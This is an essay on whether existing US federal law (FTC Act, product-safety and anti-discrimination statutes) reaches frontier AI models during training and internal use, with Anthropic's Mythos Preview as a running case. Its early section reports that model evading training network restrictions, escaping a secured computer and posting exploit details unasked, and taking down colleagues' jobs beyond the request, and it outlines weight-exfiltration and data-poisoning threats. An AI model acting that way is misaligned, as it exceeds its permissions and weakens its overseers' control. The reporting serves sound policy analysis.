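# Model Training and Internal Deployment Under Existing US Federal Law

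## From training run to release, and how an agency gets jurisdiction

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws that single out frontier models often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a company will usually train a model, test it and have its own staff use it before any customer can. US federal agencies could apply many existing statutes to AI, but Congress wrote most of them for other purposes, and most apply when a company sells something, advertises it or uses it to make a decision about a person. Whether any of them covers a model that is still inside the company depends on what happens to a model before its release (the point at which anyone outside the developer gets access) and on where an agency's power over a company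 comes from.

### The life of a frontier model

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient model to follow through the stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, covers the weeks before the announcement in some detail.

Work on a model begins with pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Mythos Preview was pretrained on material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The people with access at this stage are mainly the engineers who run the training and prepare the data. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Theft is one danger at this stage, and tampering is another. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal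 AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rogue employee, or an older model that helps produce the data, could poison the data and so corrupt the next generation of models.

Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant that follows some instructions and refuses others. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often by running code on a computer with restricted network access, and the training process rewards success. The model is therefore taking actions that can go wrong long before release. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get around the network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent, each time to download data that gave it a shortcut. The company's review sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, so even the lower rate amounts to dozens of successes.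 During training, a developer also saves snapshots of the model and keeps variants of it, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

Capability testing runs alongside training and continues after it. Anthropic did much of this testing itself and also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to look for risks such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of human control. Testers want to know the worst a model can do, so they may prefer a version without safeguards. Anthropic used such a version in a trial of how much the model helped people write a laboratory protocol for a virus. Tests can also have effects outside the test environment. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, told to break out of a secured computer and message a researcher, did both and then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

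On 24 February 2026 Anthropic opened an early version of the model to widespread internal use, after holding it back for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen quick assessments. Anthropic had not done this with any earlier model. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff often gave the model wider permissions and less supervision than its predecessors, and the company observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, the model put a user's internal technical material on a public page. In another, a researcher asked it to end a single evaluation job and it took down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Anthropic concedes that the 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in use. That admission is easier to believe than its claim that nearly all the incidents involved versions it later improved,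 because the company had little to gain from the admission and outsiders cannot check the claim.

Anthropic decided against general availability and released the model on 7 April to roughly 50 partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, extended the programme to about 150 more. After release, a developer has to deal with the risk that strangers will misuse the model and that customers will be relying on it when it fails.

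The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Employees were using early versions while Anthropic was still adjusting the training in response to what they saw, and some outside pilot users had earlier versions before the public knew the model existed. Any law that depends on a single event will be awkward to apply to such a process.

### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as "making an AI system available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". Statutes often call this "internal use". Taken literally, the paper's definition is broader than what most people mean by the term, because it would cover a tester who opens a new snapshot for an afternoon.

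*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) supplies the missing distinction between development and internal deployment. In development, people are building a tool that is not yet operational. In internal deployment, the system performs tasks and generates value, but only for the organisation that created it. Testing counts as development, because a tester runs the model to learn about it and does not depend on what it produces. By this standard, the small group that examined Mythos Preview for 24 hours was testing it, and the employees who gave it their own work from 24 February were deploying it. The distinction is still not sharp. Stix and colleagues point out that developers may discover what a model can do by using it in their own work, a practice known as dogfooding, which would give a company some basis for describing months of productive use as research.

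*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research's short summary of its longer study, distinguishes an internally deployed model from the same model on the market by its lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

Internal models can have lower safeguards because a developer can leave out the refusal training and filters it uses for a public model. Stix and colleagues reason that safeguards often reduce capability, and that a company has less incentive to perfect them for employees than for customers. They call this speculative because outsiders could see so little. Somewhat more evidence is now available. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use helpful-only versions for internal research. Anthropic's account confirms that the company used such a version of Mythos Preview in tests, but not that staff used it for everyday work. Internal models can also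 have permissions that no customer's copy has, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs.

Privileged access concerns who may use the model before outsiders can. That might be the whole company, a few teams or only the leadership, and some of the users may be other AI systems. Wider access increases the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who would notice if somebody did. Some employees may also have more control over the model than a customer would. An employee who can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, could tell the model to act in that employee's own interest.

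Privileged application is what the model does once somebody has access. Stix and colleagues describe a range from helping with routine queries, to taking over part of someone's workload, to working independently on a project of its own. They are most concerned about the use of models in AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. A model given such tasks helps build its successor and may also help decide whether that successor is safe.

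Delaney and colleagues trace the resulting harms to a model that misbehaves on its own initiative or an insider who abuses it. Either could sabotage the company's research, launch a large cyberattack, develop a biological weapon, or smuggle out a copy of the weights. They mostly leave aside theft by outside hackers, reasoning that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. This usefully confines the argument to dangers that internal deployment creates or makes worse.

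None of the three features is part of the definition, so a company that kept every safeguard in place and gave the model only clerical work would still be deploying it internally. The features explain why someone might want the law to apply at this stage, and a deployment can have more or less of each.

### How long the interval lasts

Delaney and colleagues write that Mythos Preview was available internally for "at least six weeks" before its announcement, based on the 42 days from the first wide internal use on 24 February to the public announcement on 7 April. This period excludes earlier testing. It is also not quite the time during which only Anthropic had the model, because pilot users outside the company had earlier versions.

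Other intervals have been longer. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has since shortened, citing three weeks of testing for GPT-5. But they note that three weeks is only how long METR, an outside evaluation group, had access, and that OpenAI may have been testing for longer, so the trend is uncertain. Some models may never be released. Safe Superintelligence has announced a single intended product, a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep anything it builds before then internal.

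An agency has little time to act in six weeks, because it must first find out that the model exists and then establish jurisdiction over it.

### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. No agency has general authority to prevent harm from technology, and a company that receives an order can ask a court whether Congress authorised it. Any proposal to use a statute on a model before release raises three questions: whether the statute's trigger (the event or status that makes its duties apply) has been met, what the agency may then order, and how the agency would learn the facts.

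A statute can cover a situation without authorizing the government's response to it, as in the litigation over President Trump's tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies only when the president identifies an unusual and extraordinary threat that originates largely abroad and declares a national emergency. It then gives him listed powers over property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, including powers to investigate, block, regulate and prohibit imports. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court left those declarations standing but held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. An agency could likewise lose in court if it showed that a statute covered a training run but then ordered something the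 statute does not provide for.

The third question is hardest to answer for a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A product on the market draws complaints, press coverage and independent research whether or not its maker cooperates, but internal deployment produces none of these. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information that companies would only have to disclose if they were already under oversight. Regulation can avoid this problem. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

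An agency might try to answer the first question by reading an old statute broadly, and until 2024 the courts gave it some help. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 decision, a court had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give respect to the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was enacted and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An agency that announced in 2026 that a decades-old statute covers model training could cite its expertise, but not an early or consistent reading. Where Congress has expressly given an agency discretion, the agency can still use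 it, though a court sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. And if the best reading of a broad old word covers a new technology, the agency wins without deference.

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle to ambitious readings of a statute. Courts applying it hesitate to find a highly consequential power in ambiguous words and look for "clear congressional authorization". Chief Justice Roberts relied on it in the tariff case, and counted it against the government that no president had used the 1977 act to impose a tariff in the half century of its existence. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary, so no majority adopted it, though earlier decisions such as *West Virginia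 v. EPA* still support it. For AI, the doctrine probably matters more the larger the power an agency claims. It would be a serious obstacle for an agency that read general language as a power to license every large training run, and a much smaller one for an agency that applied express words to a single company's transaction, although the agency would have to show that the words fit whether or not the court used the doctrine.

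There is some reason to expect that the wording of existing statutes will often not fit what developers do before release. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps they found to assumptions inherited from product regulation: development is over before deployment starts, risk comes from use by outsiders, and duties begin when something enters the market. But they examined recent European and US laws and bills written for AI, so their finding is at most a hint about older federal statutes. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts on AI and found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release. The older statutes need the same reading, one at a time, to find any hook, meaning an existing provision whose trigger a developer can meet before release. The claim to test is that existing federal law mostly does not apply at this stage, because Congress seldom chose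 training a model, testing it or using it inside the company as a trigger.

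## Laws triggered by sale, marketing and decisions about people

Many of the federal statutes that might cover an AI model start to apply when a company puts a product into commerce, when it makes a claim to possible buyers, or when someone uses a system to make a decision about a person's job, credit or home. Usually none of these happens before release, but if a developer causes one earlier, the law applies even though the model is still internal.

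### Placing a product in commerce

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets safety standards for ordinary goods and can ban hazardous ones. Its authority depends on whether an article is a "consumer product". CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), the agency's own compilation of the statute, defines this as an article "produced or distributed" for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's personal use, at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. The definition excludes articles that companies do not customarily make for consumers. The statute's term "distribution in commerce" covers selling a product, introducing it into commerce, and holding it for sale afterwards.

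The word "produced" seems to make the starting date earlier. A toaster is a consumer product while it is still in the factory, so a developer that trains a model in order to sell subscriptions to the public is arguably producing one from the first day of pretraining. But a consumer product must be an "article", and it is unsettled whether that word covers software that customers reach over the internet. Being a consumer product also creates few duties by itself. A manufacturer must comply with any safety rule for its product, but the CPSC has written none for AI models, and the duty to report a dangerous defect concerns products already in distribution. The statute also defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, which fits an overheating battery much better than a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software.

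The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 is a clearer example of a product law that applies before sale. Under its central ban, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* (2009), nobody may "manufacture for sale, sell, offer for sale" or introduce into interstate commerce a vehicle that does not meet an applicable safety standard. A carmaker can therefore break the law by building a noncomplying car for sale, and under the U.S. Code the Attorney General can ask a court to stop the violation. The ban does not cover an AI model unless somebody builds it into a vehicle. The definitions in OpenJurist's *Motor Vehicle Safety* limit "manufacturer" to those who make or assemble vehicles and their equipment, or import them for resale.

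Medical devices come under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease, or intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition does not mention sale. It turns on intended use, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers from evidence such as the maker's claims and the product's design. Being good at reading X-rays does not make a general-purpose model a device if its developer has neither designed nor offered it for that task. A firm's knowledge that doctors use its product in a way it did not intend is not enough by itself. The definition also excludes certain software functions, including hospital billing and other office work. A developer that trained a model to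 diagnose patients would come under the statute early, because the FDA regulates some trials on patients before any sale.

Timing is therefore only part of the reason product law doesn't cover an unreleased frontier model. "Manufacture for sale" and "intended for use" can both apply before a sale. The larger obstacle is usually the kind of product each statute covers, because Congress was writing about household goods, cars and medical equipment. A general-purpose model may stay outside these statutes even after its release.

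### Making a claim to buyers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act depends much less on what the product is. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Unfairness has a separate test. For deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements in a letter to Congress. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the Commission judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of a particular group, such as doctors, if the company aimed its claim at them. Third, the claim must be "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product.

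All of this requires someone outside the company. A developer that tells nobody about a model has made no representation. An omission can be deceptive, but only if the missing information makes a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation misleading. The FTC notes that an omission is not deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information. So the deception rule does not require a developer to announce that an internal model has become good at writing computer viruses. A manager who misled the company's own staff about that model would not be deceiving a consumer, though other laws might apply.

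The Commission has recently taken a broad view of what counts as a representation. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) was taking comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. In the FTC's theory, such distortion may conflict with companies' explicit or implied claims to consumers about how well their systems work. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the Commission's view that consumers "have a reasonable expectation" of truthful and accurate outputs. If the Commission adopts this view, engineers' training choices could become evidence in a deception case. But the case would still need consumers who had that expectation of the product, and an internal model has no consumers.

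The proposal might be difficult to enforce even then. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that AI systems already give different answers to the same question, and that the agency has no test for telling deliberate distortions from honest mistakes. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency had not said when it might issue a final version.

### Deciding about a person

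Four statutes that Congress passed between 1964 and 1974 cover much of what lawyers call consequential use, which means using a system to make or help make decisions about someone's credit, job, housing, insurance or similar interest.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful for an employer to "fail or refuse to hire" someone, or to treat an employee worse, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes it unlawful, on similar grounds, to refuse to sell or rent a home or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a creditor may not discriminate against an "applicant" in "any aspect of a credit transaction". These rules apply regardless of the technology used, so a bank that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether the recommendation came from a loan officer,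 a spreadsheet or a frontier model.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates "consumer reports". A consumer report is information from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character or way of living and is used, or expected to be used, to judge eligibility for credit, insurance or a job. The agency must take reasonable steps to make its reports accurate, and a lender or employer that turns someone down because of a report must tell that person. The Act could apply as early as pretraining, because it prohibits obtaining a consumer report without a purpose listed in the statute, and training a general-purpose model doesn't obviously fit any of those purposes. A developer that bought credit files as training data could therefore violate the Act.

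With that exception, the duties fall mainly on the lender, landlord, employer or reporting agency, and rarely on the company that built the software. But in 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's lawsuit go forward against Workday, whose software screens candidates for other companies, on the theory that Workday acted as those employers' agent. A developer could face the same argument only after it had taken over part of an employer's work.

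How far these statutes can restrain AI is also disputed. A model can learn skewed patterns from past decisions without anyone instructing it to discriminate. Under the legal theory of "disparate impact", an employer or lender may have to justify a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group much more than others. Law firm Spencer Fane's note *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* describes the administration's position that this theory is not viable under the fair-lending statutes. The theory is more secure under Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Rejected job applicants can still sue on that basis even if federal agencies stop bringing such cases.

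### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer starts training a general-purpose model on 1 January and finishes on 31 May. On 1 June it gives all its staff access to the model, and they use it for six weeks to write code and run experiments. On 13 July it starts selling access to the public and to other businesses. It bought no credit files, made no claims about the model before 13 July and did not use it on applicants or customers.

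The developer was an employer long before January, so Title VII already governed its hiring. The table shows when each statute first applies because of what someone does with this model.

| Statute | Event that matters | First day in the example | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act | A product made for consumers goes into distribution | 13 July, if online software is an "article" at all | The developer |
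| Vehicle Safety Act | Somebody manufactures a vehicle or its equipment for sale | No day in the example; later, if a carmaker builds the model into a car | The carmaker, and possibly its supplier |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (devices) | Somebody intends the model for a medical purpose | No day in the example; later, if a company designs or offers it for diagnosis | That company |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (deception) | Somebody makes a claim to consumers | 13 July, with the launch advertising | The developer |
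| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A creditor deals with an applicant | On or after 13 July, when a lender first uses the model on an applicant | The lender |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Somebody compiles, obtains or acts on a consumer report | On or after 13 July, when a customer first uses the model for this | The reporting agency or the user of the report |
| Title VII | An employer makes an employment decision | On or after 13 July, when a customer first screens candidates with the model | The customer, as employer |
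| Fair Housing Act | Somebody decides about a sale, a tenancy or a home loan | On or after 13 July, when a landlord or lender first uses the model for this | The landlord, seller or lender |

For more than six months, none of these statutes applies to the model. Yet by 1 June it may have every capability it will have at launch and fewer safeguards. When the model launches on 13 July, only the deception rule clearly applies to the developer, and it governs what the developer tells people about the model. Most of the other duties arise later, from what customers do, and fall on the customers.

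### When an internal model is already covered

In a variation of the example, the developer uses the unreleased model on 10 June to rank applicants for its own engineering jobs. Title VII applies to this use even though launch is five weeks away, and the developer can't defend itself by saying that the system is internal, experimental or unknown to the public. The model affects people outside the company even though only employees use it. If the ranking puts women at the bottom, a rejected applicant may have a claim, and a court could order the company to change its hiring and compensate her.

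The Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply on the same day, depending on where the information came from. If the model reads only the applications that candidates sent in, there is probably no consumer report, because no reporting agency supplied the information. A developer that buys background checks and gives them to the model needs each applicant's written permission and must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

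Neither statute would give a court much reason to examine the model's other work, which might include launching training runs or writing attack code for a security team. A judge who found discrimination could stop the developer from using the model to rank applicants, but would have no basis in Title VII for stopping the other work. The applicant would also have to suspect that a model had ranked her, which is harder when nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

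Suppose that on 20 June the developer gives one outside security consultant a login and pays the consultant to look for weaknesses. This counts as a release, but it triggers almost none of the laws in the table. If the consultant works in another state, the access might count as delivery into commerce under the broad verbs in the product statutes, but a model supplied to one hired expert is not a consumer product, a car or a medical device. The consultant also has not bought anything, so it would be hard to describe a false statement about the model as a deception about a purchase.

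Two small changes could trigger these laws. If the consultant pays for access, the developer's claims about the model become claims to a customer, and the deception rule may apply. If the contractor is a recruiter who uses the model to rank the developer's applicants, Title VII applies as it did when the developer's own staff ranked them. The number of people with access doesn't matter in either case. Similarly, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview probably did little to bring the model under consumer product law, because the company was not selling to the public.

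Early advertising is the easiest of these cases for an agency to pursue. Suppose the developer announces on 1 July that its coming model "cannot help anyone build a weapon", but its own tests show otherwise. The model is still internal, but the developer has now made a claim to consumers. The FTC considers whether a claim is likely to mislead and does not need to show that it misled anyone. It presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. It also takes the position that a deceptive first contact with a buyer can violate the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Correcting the statement on launch day would therefore not necessarily fix the problem.

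The deception rule is limited to commercial speech, which matters for AI companies because they publish a lot of research. The FTC (2016) confined itself to such speech in a later policy statement on advertising, citing a 1988 tobacco case for the factors that decide what is commercial. A launch advertisement is clearly commercial, a technical paper about an unreleased model might not be, and a system card published alongside a product announcement falls somewhere in between. The rule gives developers an awkward incentive to make no safety claims, since that avoids liability for inaccurate ones.

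In each of these cases, the law protects a particular person from a particular effect, such as losing a job to discrimination or buying a product because of a false claim. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon has no such effect until someone uses it. The FTC came closer to regulating capability in its order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but it has since set that order aside. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the consumer protection lawyer DiResta interprets this as a move away from legal theories that might burden AI innovation, while the agency continues to pursue deceptive claims about what AI products can do.

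A broader legal survey weakly supports the same reading. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, considers whether the government could track and license frontier models without new legislation. Its short answer is "no". The author deliberately included even doubtful authorities, yet the memo's summary lists none of the product-safety or anti-discrimination statutes in the table, and only the FTC's consumer protection powers among the laws discussed here. This suggests that the omitted statutes were not obvious candidates, but it is weak evidence because the author was looking for ways to license models and may never have examined these statutes.

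### Why Congress chose these triggers

One reason is that regulators can see these events. A sale produces an invoice, and an advertisement reaches the public. Some of the statutes about decisions also require the decision-maker to produce evidence. For example, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, who then knows which company made the decision and can demand the reasons.

Laws with these triggers also protect identifiable people, such as buyers and applicants. In the Consumer Product Safety Act, Congress found that users often cannot anticipate the risks of complex products or guard against them, and the statute lets injured people sue for damages. That reasoning applies poorly to a developer's employees, who may understand their model better than anyone else. It was also never meant to address dangers to strangers who haven't bought or applied for anything. If an internal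 model helped someone cause a disaster, there would be many victims whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

The statutory definitions give less evidence that Congress wanted to leave companies free to experiment, though the structure of the laws is consistent with that aim. Most prototypes never reach a customer, so a rule that applies at sale leaves them alone and lets the regulator concentrate on the products that do. Congress has also treated research as a way to make products safer. The purpose clause of the Vehicle Safety Act, in the U.S. Code (2022), calls for "needed safety research and development" alongside safety standards. Kwon and Casper see the same concern in the debate about AI, where a badly drawn line between testing and use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

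The Constitution also helps explain why the older laws refer so often to "commerce". Congress regulates business largely through its power over commerce among the states, and a sale across a state line is the safest ground for using that power. In the CPSC statute, Congress found it necessary to regulate products whose distribution or use affects interstate commerce. But this is a poor explanation for leaving internal AI models alone today, because a company that trains a model in data centres in several states, and has staff across the country working with it, affects interstate commerce by any modern standard. Congress could probably have made that activity a trigger, but when it wrote these statutes, it had little reason to think that a product could endanger the public while only its maker was using it.

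## What the Federal Trade Commission can do before a release

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand a company's records about an unreleased model without showing that the company has broken any law. To make the company change how it trains, tests or uses the model, the FTC has to establish a violation, which is much harder before release. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair" acts and practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claims to anyone, so this prohibition is the consumer law most likely to apply to a model that is still internal.

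### Whether work on an unreleased model can be unfair

Section 5's requirement that conduct be "in or affecting commerce" is easy to meet before a sale, since training a model in several states already affects commerce. Until 1975 the section covered only acts "in commerce". Congress added "or affecting" so that the FTC could pursue local conduct with effects in other states.

The test for unfairness is a bigger obstacle. Congress added it to the statute in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n), to restrain the FTC, which had once used the word "unfair" very freely. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

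An internal model can cause substantial injury. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC counted financial loss and danger to health or safety as substantial injury, and accepted that a small harm to many people can be enough. A model that escaped during testing and emptied people's bank accounts would meet the injury requirement, whether or not the developer meant to sell it. If a model could do this but hasn't, it has injured nobody, and the FTC would need to identify something the developer did with it, such as testing it on a machine with a route to the internet, and connect that conduct to injury to people outside the company.

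The people harmed have to be consumers, but they do not have to be the developer's customers. The company Neovi ran a website where anyone could create and send a cheque drawn on whatever bank account they typed in. Fraudsters used it to take money from people who had never dealt with the site, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held Neovi liable for an unfair practice. Consumers also do not have to use the technology themselves. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case about facial recognition software that only its own staff operated, to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the software had wrongly flagged shoppers, whom employees then followed or accused. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

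It is less clear whether a business counts as a consumer. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, mostly when they bought something. A technology company whose servers a model breaks into is more doubtful, though its users might count if the model took their data. People who die in an epidemic are consumers only in the general sense that everyone is. The Institute for Law & AI cites commentators who consider unfairness an "awkward tool" for dangers the FTC has not traditionally dealt with, such as weapons development.

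The developer must also be responsible for the injury, but it can be responsible even if a criminal caused the injury more directly. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the hotel company Wyndham could be liable after hackers stole its customers' card details, because the theft was foreseeable. With an internal model there may be no criminal to blame. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) recounts a September interview in which the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that logs showed AI systems following their instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, the harm is easier to attribute to the developer. The developer might reply that it told the model to pass a test, not to attack anyone, but that defence is weak if earlier tests had gone wrong in the same way.

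Before anyone has been hurt, an FTC unfairness case depends on the word "likely", and the main dispute about its meaning is unresolved. LabMD, a medical laboratory, left a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network. The FTC could not identify a patient who had suffered identity theft as a result. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because he took "likely" to mean probable. The Commission reversed him in 2016, reasoning that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. A federal appeals court doubted that reading when it suspended the Commission's order later that year. In 2018 the court threw out the order for a different reason and did not decide what "likely" means.

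The meaning of "likely" could decide a case about a frontier model. Suppose each round of a developer's cyberattack tests has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the personal data of 10 million people. On the FTC's reading, the size of the possible injury might be enough. A judge who takes "likely" to mean probable would dismiss a case about one round. But the statute refers to an "act or practice", so the FTC could challenge the developer's practice of running such tests. Over 200 independent rounds, the chance of at least one exposure is about 63 percent, which is likely on either reading. The FTC would therefore do better to challenge a repeated practice than a single training run, and it would need records of past failures to estimate the risk.

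In the Wyndham case, the court observed that conduct can be unfair before it injures anyone, although hackers had already caused some injury there. A federal judge in California was stricter in 2017, in a case about D-Link internet cameras and routers that the FTC considered insecure. He dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had been taken. These decisions leave room for the FTC to bring a case over a near miss, but a case brought after an injury would be much safer legally.

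The requirement that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury is easy to meet. People can't protect themselves from a model they don't know exists, and they can't switch to a competitor if they were never customers.

The last requirement compares the injury with benefits to consumers or competition. A developer would argue that testing a model for dangerous abilities makes the eventual product safer, and that rivals would overtake the developer if it stopped testing. This is a good argument against a case that attacks testing itself, but it is much weaker if the FTC objects only to a missing precaution, because the relevant benefit is then what the developer saved by omitting it. In its data security cases, the FTC likewise objected that companies had skipped reasonable protections, not that they kept customer records.

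The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the FTC could use such cases as a model for AI safety, and could end up with something resembling a licensing regime. But its theory depends on release, because the unfair practice it describes is the commercial release of a model that the company developed without following good safety practice. Under this theory, the developer's conduct during training would be evidence, but a developer that kept the model to itself would not be committing a violation.

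### What the FTC could order

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judges and order a company to stop, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. It may go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The words "about to" allow a suit before a release, but only if the expected conduct would itself be a violation. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a past violation is not enough for such a suit. A developer that suspended its tests after an accident and tightened its controls could therefore argue that nothing unlawful was happening or imminent. If that argument succeeded, the FTC would be left with the slower administrative route.

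An order must also be specific. The appeals court rejected the LabMD order in 2018 because it required a "reasonable" security programme without naming any practice the company had to stop. An order to test models "safely" would have the same defect. The FTC could instead order a developer to keep test machines physically disconnected from the internet, or to have a person approve any test that involves attacking software. Writing such an order requires technical knowledge that the FTC might have to get from the developer.

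The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the resulting order. It could also write a rule against an unfair practice that is widespread in the industry and fine companies that knowingly break it. The rule would have to meet the same unfairness test, and rulemaking involves hearings and usually takes years.

### Models built on unlawfully obtained data

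The FTC doesn't need to show that an unreleased model is likely to cause injury if the developer broke the law when it obtained its training data. The violation is then complete before training begins, whether or not the company ever releases the model. The FTC has several times required companies to delete both the data and the algorithms or models built from it.

| Company | Date of order or settlement | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
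|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | December 2019 | It collected Facebook data through a personality quiz after telling users it would not take identifying information | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it |
| Everalbum | May 2021 | It misled users of a photo app about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures | Photos of people who had closed their accounts, face data taken without consent, and models developed with users' photos or videos |
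| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo | March 2022 | They collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The children's data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Ring | May 2023 | It let staff and contractors watch customers' home videos, and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |

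The Ring case is closest to a frontier developer's work because the FTC objected to the training itself. Employees and contractors used customers' videos to improve the company's software, and customers had no way of knowing.

These orders are weaker precedents than they look. No court has had to decide, over a company's objection, whether the FTC can make it destroy a model. Everalbum, WW and Ring settled, and Cambridge Analytica, which was in bankruptcy, did not contest its case. The models in these cases were also much smaller than a frontier model, and the disputed data made up a larger share of their training data. If a developer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and one batch of data was tainted, a judge might well consider deleting the model excessive.

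The theory also requires that the developer got or used the data unlawfully. Much pretraining data comes from public web pages, and the developer made no promise to the people who wrote them. The FTC would have a better case if a company trained a new model on its customers' private conversations after promising not to. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company might act unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its privacy terms to allow AI training on data it already held.

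Deletion is a drastic remedy, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A developer that had to destroy a model could train another on lawful data, and the replacement might be just as good at writing attack code.

### False statements about internal safety

A company can also deceive consumers about what it does in private. In 2002 Microsoft settled an FTC case over Passport, a service that stored people's passwords and payment details. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated how well it protected this information, but did not allege that anyone had broken in. Under the settlement Microsoft had to maintain a security programme and have an independent expert assess it every two years.

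A frontier developer makes similar statements when it describes how it tests models. If it tells the public that it runs dangerous tests only on isolated machines under constant supervision, and its engineers know that it doesn't, the statement is false even before the model is released. The FTC would not need to show that an accident was likely. It presumes that safety claims matter to consumers, but the Passport case was easier on this point because Microsoft's customers were trusting the company with their own passwords. Someone who pays for a chatbot has a less obvious reason to care how its maker tests a different model. The FTC could answer that people choose between AI companies partly on their reputation for safety, especially if the company advertises that reputation.

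An FTC order in a deception case might only forbid the company to misrepresent its practices, and the company could comply by saying less about them. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that most of the FTC's data security cases ended in settlements that required specific precautions and outside audits. A deception case could give the FTC similar supervision over a developer's testing if the developer agreed to it.

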